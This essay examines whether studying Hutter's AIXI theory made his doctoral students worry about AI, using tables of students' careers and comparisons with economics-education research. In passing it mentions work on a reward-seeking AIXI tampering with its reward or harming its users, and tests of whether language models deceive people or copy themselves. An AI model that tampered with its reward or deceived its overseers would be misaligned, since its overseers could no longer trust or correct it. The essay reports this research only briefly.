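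He also accepted that AIXI is a poor guide to giving a machine exactly the right values, because results about ideal agents hold only approximately for real ones, and a small error in a machine's values might be disastrous. He hoped instead to carry over cruder properties, such as short-sightedness or pessimism about unfamiliar situations. AIXI Labs says it isn't sure how closely real agents will approach AIXI, or by what path. Wyeth provisionally defends AIXI as the simplest model rich enough to express the problem of aligning a superintelligence.

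Theorists have fixed some of AIXI's older faults. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and so treat themselves as part of the world. These agents can account for others that reason as they do, so they can cooperate in ways AIXI cannot. Yudkowsky had challenged AIXI on this point in 2003.

None of this makes AIXI a reliable model of current chatbots, but a worried student may not need a reliable model. Wyeth wrote that because AIXI pursues its reward and nothing else, "it is very hard to deceive oneself that AIXI is friendly". A student who already believes AI is dangerous can study an agent that is plainly dangerous and prove which changes remove the danger.

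### Hutter's own turn towards safety

Hutter's safety papers have usually had a student or former student as first author. Everitt led the 2018 review, and Cohen led the papers on the boxed agent, pessimism, reward and imitation. The 2022 paper on reward is the most striking of these, because Hutter had denied in 2012 saying that AIXI would kill its users, and he had now co-written a paper that reached that conclusion. He can hold both positions because the paper's conclusion depends on certain assumptions.

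Hutter's 2024 keynote at the Australian AI Safety Forum, based on the safety chapter of the new textbook, was titled "ASI Safety via AIXI" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The title presents the theory as a tool for safety, a use Legg had recommended in his thesis 16 years earlier. But safety has not become Hutter's main subject. The abstract for his November 2025 lecture in Adelaide covers AIXI's optimality, variants and applications in the way he has long presented them (AIML 2025). That same month, he and Wyeth both lectured in a University of Sydney programme on the mathematics of AI safety. He seems to discuss safety when the audience has come to hear about it.

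The universal AI community site, launched in July 2025, gives the clearest view of what Hutter and Wyeth each wanted. Hutter wanted regular meetings between conferences, some funding for independent researchers, and other senior people to advise the applicants he didn't have time to advise himself. His message to a mailing list, *AIT&ML Community Hub (live now)* (2025), invited anyone interested in Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and advertised a symposium whose listed topics included data compression and kernel methods but not safety. Two weeks later Wyeth, who had built most of the site, announced it on LessWrong in *Launching new AIXI research community website + reading group(s)*. He wrote that he would now like to open the community to AI safety researchers. When a reader asked why the community couldn't just use LessWrong, the answer was that the wider community were "mostly not rationalists".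 The next symposium, which Wyeth advertised in April 2026, had "AI Safety Applications" in its title.

By then, funders were supporting universal AI because of safety. Hutter is research director of AIXI Labs, whose name now also stands for "AI X-risk Initiative". Its supporters include the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. AIXI Labs advertised a job paying £120,000 to £160,000 a year for a researcher to test the theory's predictions on agents built from language models, with no previous knowledge of AIXI required. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board advertises the lab's quarterly fellowships, which pay roughly £5,000 to £10,000. Students who moved into safety used to learn the theory before finding a job in the field, but someone can now take the job first and learn the theory there.

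Hutter's public tone remains mostly hopeful. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long report he wrote with Legg, Orseau, Wyeth and others, treats universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence and mainly discusses how fast AI might approach it. Hutter also published *Job-Less Utopia* in 2026, a book for general readers written with a great deal of help from the AI model Claude. In it he argues that AGI and robots will take over people's jobs and that governments can tax the proceeds to support everyone. A blogger who reviewed the book, hoping for an account of the future without doom, found the economics mostly obvious and the politics unconvincing. Judging by the passages in the review, the danger the book takes most seriously is that people who can no longer strike will lose their hold over those in power, which is a threat from other people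 and does not involve reward tampering.

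## Counting the students who did not go into safety

Legg, Leike and Everitt are well known partly because they work on AI safety, so we can't tell from their careers how often Hutter's students went into the field. For that we need a list of all his doctoral students.

No public database comes close to a full list of Hutter's doctoral students. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists only Joel Veness and omits Legg, whose thesis names Hutter as supervisor. Hutter's *Complete SiteMap of Marcus Hutter' HomePage* records two filled doctoral posts, from 2003 and 2006. Most other names come from theses and from the 87 publications that ML Anthology lists for him. The eleven people below finished doctorates that Hutter supervised, or very probably supervised. A few others may be missing.

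| Student | Began | Subject of doctorate | Sign of worry beforehand | Main work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2003 | AIXI, measuring intelligence | None known | Building AGI, leading safety work |
| Paola Rancoita | Probably 2006 | Cancer statistics | None known | Medical statistics |
| Joel Veness | By 2010 | Approximating AIXI | None known | Learning algorithms |
| Srimal Jayawardena | Unknown | Detecting car damage in photographs | None known | Unknown |
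| Tor Lattimore | By 2011 | Limits of general agents | None known | Bandit theory |
| Phuong Nguyen | By 2012 | Feature reinforcement learning | None known | Unknown |
| Mayank Daswani | By 2013 | Feature reinforcement learning | None known | Unknown |
| Jan Leike | By 2014 | AIXI, optimality | Recalled in 2019, no document | Safety |
| Tom Everitt | By 2015 | Safe AGI | None known | Safety |
| Sultan Majeed | By 2018 | Abstraction in general agents | None known | Unknown |
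| Elliot Catt | 2018 | Foundations of universal AI | None known | Unclear |

"By" gives the earliest year the student is known to have worked with Hutter, so some may have started a year or two earlier. The fourth column is nearly empty, and none of the eleven is known to have expressed fear of an AI catastrophe in writing before the doctorate.

Two of the theses had little to do with AIXI. Rancoita's *Stochastic methods in cancer research. Applications to genomics and angiogenesis* (2011) improved a method of Hutter's for finding where a tumour's DNA has lost or gained copies of a stretch of the genome. Hutter was one of Rancoita's three advisers. Jayawardena's *Image based automatic vehicle damage detection* matched photographs of damaged cars to computer models of undamaged ones. Jayawardena's link to Hutter is the least certain in the table, though Hutter described a project on the same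 matching problem.

Nguyen's *Feature reinforcement learning agents* and Daswani's *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs* were closer to the theory. Both are about feature reinforcement learning, Hutter's more practical approach to general agents. It searches for a rule that reduces an agent's long history to a few useful facts, such as whether the last door it passed was red, so that ordinary learning methods can use them. A student could spend years on this without thinking much about AIXI itself.

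The share who went into safety therefore depends on who counts as having studied the theory, and on what became of the people whose later work is unknown or unclear.

| Students counted | Safety | Other work | Unknown or unclear | Share in safety if none of the unknowns joined | Share if all of them did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All doctorates | 3 | 3 | 5 | 27% | 73% |
| General agents, including AIXI | 3 | 2 | 4 | 33% | 78% |
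| AIXI and closely related theory | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |

Legg is a borderline case because he has spent at least as much effort on building AGI as on making it safe. Counting him among the students who did not go into safety lowers the share who did from 33 per cent to 22.

The lower figures are more likely to be right. Safety researchers publish, speak at workshops and appear on podcasts, so a student of Hutter's who had made a career of safety would probably be easy to find. The exception is Catt, who has done some safety work. A reasonable guess is that three or four of the nine who studied general agents went into safety. That is still a far higher share than among all AI doctoral students in those years, so it needs explaining. But with so few students, three out of nine is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere between about 7 and 70 per cent.

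### The people left out of the table

Adding master's and honours students would make the group look more worried. Filan and Cohen became safety researchers and Aslanides later published on safety, while what Martin did later is unknown. But most of these students are familiar because of their safety work, so adding them would bring back the bias the list was meant to remove. Few people ask Suraj Narayanan Sasikumar, who wrote a 2017 paper on exploration with Martin, Everitt and Hutter, what he thinks about AI risk.

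Hutter also filled postdoctoral posts in 2003, 2005, 2007 and 2009. Neither Jan Poland nor Peter Sunehag is known for safety research. Poland, hired to investigate AIXI in the same year as Legg, published with Hutter on prediction and later worked on industrial optimisation at the engineering company ABB. Sunehag wrote several papers with Hutter on general agents between 2010 and 2015, then went to DeepMind and studied how groups of learning agents cooperate.

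Three more people, Matthew Aitchison, Samuel Yang-Zhao and David Quarel, are hard to classify as Hutter's students. All three published with him while affiliated with the Australian National University, but he may have been only one of several supervisors. Cohen took his doctorate at Oxford, and Wyeth is still working on his at Waterloo.

Hutter's joint papers also indicate how his students spent their time. ML Anthology lists 87, of which about five are mainly about safety, and Cohen is first author of four of those. The list is missing some papers, including the one on corrupted rewards, but the great majority of the group's work was on prediction, learning and exploration.

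### Lattimore and Veness

Tor Lattimore knew the theory as well as anyone in the group. His *Theory of general reinforcement learning* describes the "grand dream" of an agent that could play chess, do the washing up, make money in finance and generally act with superhuman intelligence. Like Hutter, he ignored how much computation an agent would need, and he asked how quickly any agent could learn and in how many kinds of environment.

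Some of his answers were discouraging. In 2011 he and Hutter showed that no deterministic agent can meet a strong standard of optimality, which requires its performance to approach the best possible in every computable environment and stay there. An agent has to keep experimenting in case it has missed something, and each time a deterministic agent experiments, its performance drops again. An agent that experiments at random, with a smaller and smaller probability, loses less and less on average. Cohen, Catt and Hutter later used this idea to build an agent that meets the standard.

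Lattimore had also encountered the arguments about danger, or at least worked with people who made them. In 2013 he, Orseau and Hutter published a paper on knowledge-seeking agents, a type of agent that Ring and Orseau had recommended as a remedy for the delusion box. He also worked with Leike on Thompson sampling. Yet after his doctorate he went to the University of Alberta for two years, and he became known for his work on bandit theory. His book with Csaba Szepesvári, *Bandit Algorithms* (2020), is a standard text.

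A bandit problem is a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Suppose one machine pays 1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.5. Someone who picks at random loses an average of 0.05 per pull compared with always using the better machine, or 500 over 10,000 pulls. A good method keeps choosing the machine whose odds could plausibly be the best, and would lose roughly 50. Pulling a lever doesn't change the machines or what the player can do next. The player has nothing to plan for and no reward button to seize, so the problem lacks the feature of AIXI that frightens people.

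Joel Veness, by contrast, tried to make AIXI run. The Monte Carlo approximation he published in 2011 with Kee Siong Ng, Hutter and others replaces both impossible parts of the equation, and it is the program that learned Pac-Man and simple poker.

In place of all programs, it uses all the rules that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. Each rule is a tree. The simplest ignores the past altogether, and a slightly larger one makes one prediction after a 0 and another after a 1. Simpler trees get more weight, as in Solomonoff's method. If the program can look back two bits, there are five possible trees. The one that ignores the past has weight 1/2, and the other four have 1/8 each. The number of trees grows extremely fast, because each half of a tree can be any smaller tree:

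$$N_D = 1 + N_{D-1}^2,\qquad N_0 = 1$$

Here D is the number of previous bits the program can use. There are 458,330 trees when D is 5 and about 210 billion when D is 6. But the trees overlap so much that the program can average over all of them by updating only D + 1 entries after each new bit.

For planning, Veness and his co-authors replaced the long alternation of sums and maxima with sampling. The program uses its predictions to simulate possible futures, tries the more promising actions more often, and takes the action that did best in the simulations.

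An agent like this remembers a little and looks a few moves ahead, so it can't trick anybody. After years of work on it, a student might well be more struck by the gap between AIXI and any real machine than by AIXI's dangers. Veness went on to DeepMind, where he co-wrote the 2015 paper on the Atari program. His later papers with Hutter continue the predictive half of universal AI. One describes a new kind of neural network, and another shows that a language model can be used as a powerful file compressor.

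Lattimore and Veness are counterexamples to the claim that close study of AIXI sends people into safety research. They are weaker evidence about worry, because a person can fear AI and still work on something else, and neither is known to have said publicly how likely he thinks a catastrophe is.

When the students began may matter more than these two careers. Five of the nine students who worked on general agents had begun by 2013, and of those five only Legg is known to have taken up safety. Two of the four who began later, Leike and Everitt, also did. Both groups studied the same equation, but the later students also had a LessWrong group in Canberra, Leike's workshops and Bostrom's book. If the mathematics alone produced the worry, the earlier students ought to have shown it too, though they had fewer published results on reward tampering to learn from. The comparison is only suggestive,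 because if the three safety careers were assigned at random among the nine students, at least two would fall in the later group about two times in five.

Catt is an example of how such influence might have worked. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) argued that improving approximations of AIXI would eventually lead to practical AGI, which is the ambition of someone who wants to build it. But one chapter is about an agent that explores under a human mentor's guidance, and Catt ran the experiments for it. In the acknowledgements, he thanked "Michael C", surely Cohen, for helping him understand AGI and safety.

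### Schmidhuber's group

Hutter worked out much of the theory at IDSIA in Switzerland, in a group led by Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose own work shared much of its mathematics. Schmidhuber devised the original speed prior, which Filan, Leike and Hutter later built on. He also applied practical forms of universal search, which tries out programs in parallel and gives the short ones more time. In 2003 he proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will bring more reward. He also sat on the committee that accepted Legg's thesis, whose last chapter covered the dangers of superintelligence.

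In 2011 the LessWrong contributor who questioned Legg put similar questions to Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber said the probability that badly made AI would wipe people out was low for the next few months. He thought attempts to permit only provably friendly AIs were doomed. He expected that once somebody published a workable recipe for self-improving AI, many people would use it with different goals, and competition for resources would decide which goals survived. Legg, in the same series, called AI his top risk for the century.

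Schmidhuber has since sounded more cheerful. In 2017 he told the *Guardian* that superintelligent machines would take about as much notice of people as people take of ants. He expects them to be interested mainly in one another, and to spread into space, where most of the resources are. In 2023 he told the same newspaper that AI research couldn't be stopped, and that it shouldn't be because nearly all of it aims to make human lives longer, healthier and easier.

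The comparison with ants is not very reassuring, since builders destroy anthills without having anything against ants. An AIXI with something to lose would also not ignore people who could switch it off. But Schmidhuber knows the mathematics and expects such machines to surpass people, so he is clearly not relaxed out of a belief that they are impossible. He differs from Legg about what goals the machines would have and how much those goals would matter. If Carl Shulman was right that Schmidhuber once partly conceded to Yudkowsky in conversation, the concession has had little effect on what Schmidhuber says in public.

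Schmidhuber's students are a less useful comparison. Sepp Hochreiter, who worked with him in Munich on long short-term memory (LSTM), which became a very successful type of neural network, is now a professor in Linz. Alex Graves, Daan Wierstra and Tom Schaul wrote doctorates with him and went on to work on learning systems at DeepMind. None of the four is known mainly for safety research. But this too is a list of well-known names, not a full one, and most of Schmidhuber's students studied neural networks, not AIXI. Their careers fit equally well with universal AI having made students worry and with worried students having chosen Hutter over Schmidhuber.

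### DeepMind as an employer

Six of the nine students who studied general agents worked at DeepMind at some point, if Legg counts as an employee along with Veness, Lattimore, Leike, Everitt and Catt. Aslanides, Sunehag and Orseau also worked there, and Hutter joined in 2019. Selection after their studies explains part of this concentration, since Legg knew the value of the training.

Openings at DeepMind don't explain who worked on safety. Veness was there by early 2015, before its safety research was visible. By 2017 Orseau, Leike and Everitt were all doing safety research there, but Leike and Everitt had started theirs in Canberra. Lattimore finished at Alberta in 2016 and joined DeepMind, which had safety researchers by then, but he kept working on bandits. If openings alone had drawn in anyone with the right mathematics, he would have been an obvious recruit.

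The prospect of a job in AI safety could still have influenced them. By 2015 a doctoral student could see that money was coming into the field and choose topics accordingly. There is no sign that Leike or Everitt did so, but neither would have had much reason to mention it.

The people who turned to safety only after joining DeepMind are less prominent. Aslanides spent about five years there before his name appeared on a well-known safety paper. Catt and Aitchison co-wrote "Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities" (2024) with Hutter and others. It describes tests of whether language models can deceive people, break into computers or copy themselves to new machines. Catt had already written about safe exploration, so the job mainly changed the kind of safety work he did.

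### How to separate selection from teaching

Economists have faced a similar question about their own students, who give less to good causes than other students do. Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, used University of Washington records to track individual students' donations to social programmes and the microeconomics courses they took over time. If future economics majors gave less from the start, the difference was due to selection. If students' giving fell after a course, relative to that of similar students who had not taken it, the course was probably responsible.

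In a study of student donations, economics majors were less likely to donate, but their courses did not reduce their giving further, perhaps because they already thought like economists. Students in other majors did become less likely to donate after studying economics. Guptara (2011) gives the fall as 2 per cent after an introductory course and between 3.7 and 7.9 per cent after an intermediate one. Pacific Standard's *Are People Who Major in Economics More Anti-Social* reported that selection and teaching both play a role, which is true but leaves out that they affected different students.

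Hutter's doctoral students resemble the majors because they chose to spend several years on the subject, and some may have arrived already holding whatever views it encourages. If the theory can change minds, the effect should be easier to find in people who did not seek it out, such as computing students who took Hutter's 2010 course in Canberra on the foundations of AI because it fitted their timetable.

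A proper study would survey AIXI students about AI risk before the first lecture, after the last one and again some years later, and ask students taking a different AI course the same questions. Suppose 30 per cent of the AIXI students are worried at the start and 45 per cent at the end, compared with 10 and 20 per cent in the other course. The 20-point gap at the start is due to selection. Worry then rose by 15 points in the AIXI course and 10 in the other, so the theory accounts for at most 5 points of the rise, and the remaining 10 presumably come from the news or from friends.

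The study would need about 200 students in each course to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent, and about 1,000 in each to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 14 per cent, which is closer to the effects Guptara reports. Hutter has supervised roughly a dozen doctorates in twenty years, and he is unlikely to add many. He writes in *Available Jobs and Student Projects* that he can now co-supervise new doctoral students only in exceptional circumstances.

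Bauman and Rose's critics also questioned whether donations measure generosity. The economist Steven Landsburg objected that students who have studied the merits of capitalism are naturally less likely to support its detractors. Bauman pointed to a study by Frey and Meier in Zurich, where the money went to needy and foreign students (Econlib 2011). Nearly 60 per cent of students gave, but economics students again gave less than the rest. Frey and Meier attributed the difference to selection, not teaching. In *My new paper with Elaina Rose on economics education*, Bauman had announced the work under a title with the phrase "more selfish", but the published title has "donate less", which is what the data show.

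Careers in AI safety are an equally imperfect measure of worry. An unworried student might write a safety paper because a friend suggested a good theorem, and a worried one might go into medical statistics. Researchers would have to ask people directly how likely they think a catastrophe is.

It is too late to survey Hutter's students before their training, but some may have written down what they believed at the time. On his website, Hutter asks applicants for a letter of interest of one or two pages and an explanation of how they found the site. Any letters that he or the university has kept would predate the training and come from future bandit theorists as well as future safety researchers. A letter that mentioned a fear of AI would be better evidence of selection than anything now known about the eleven.
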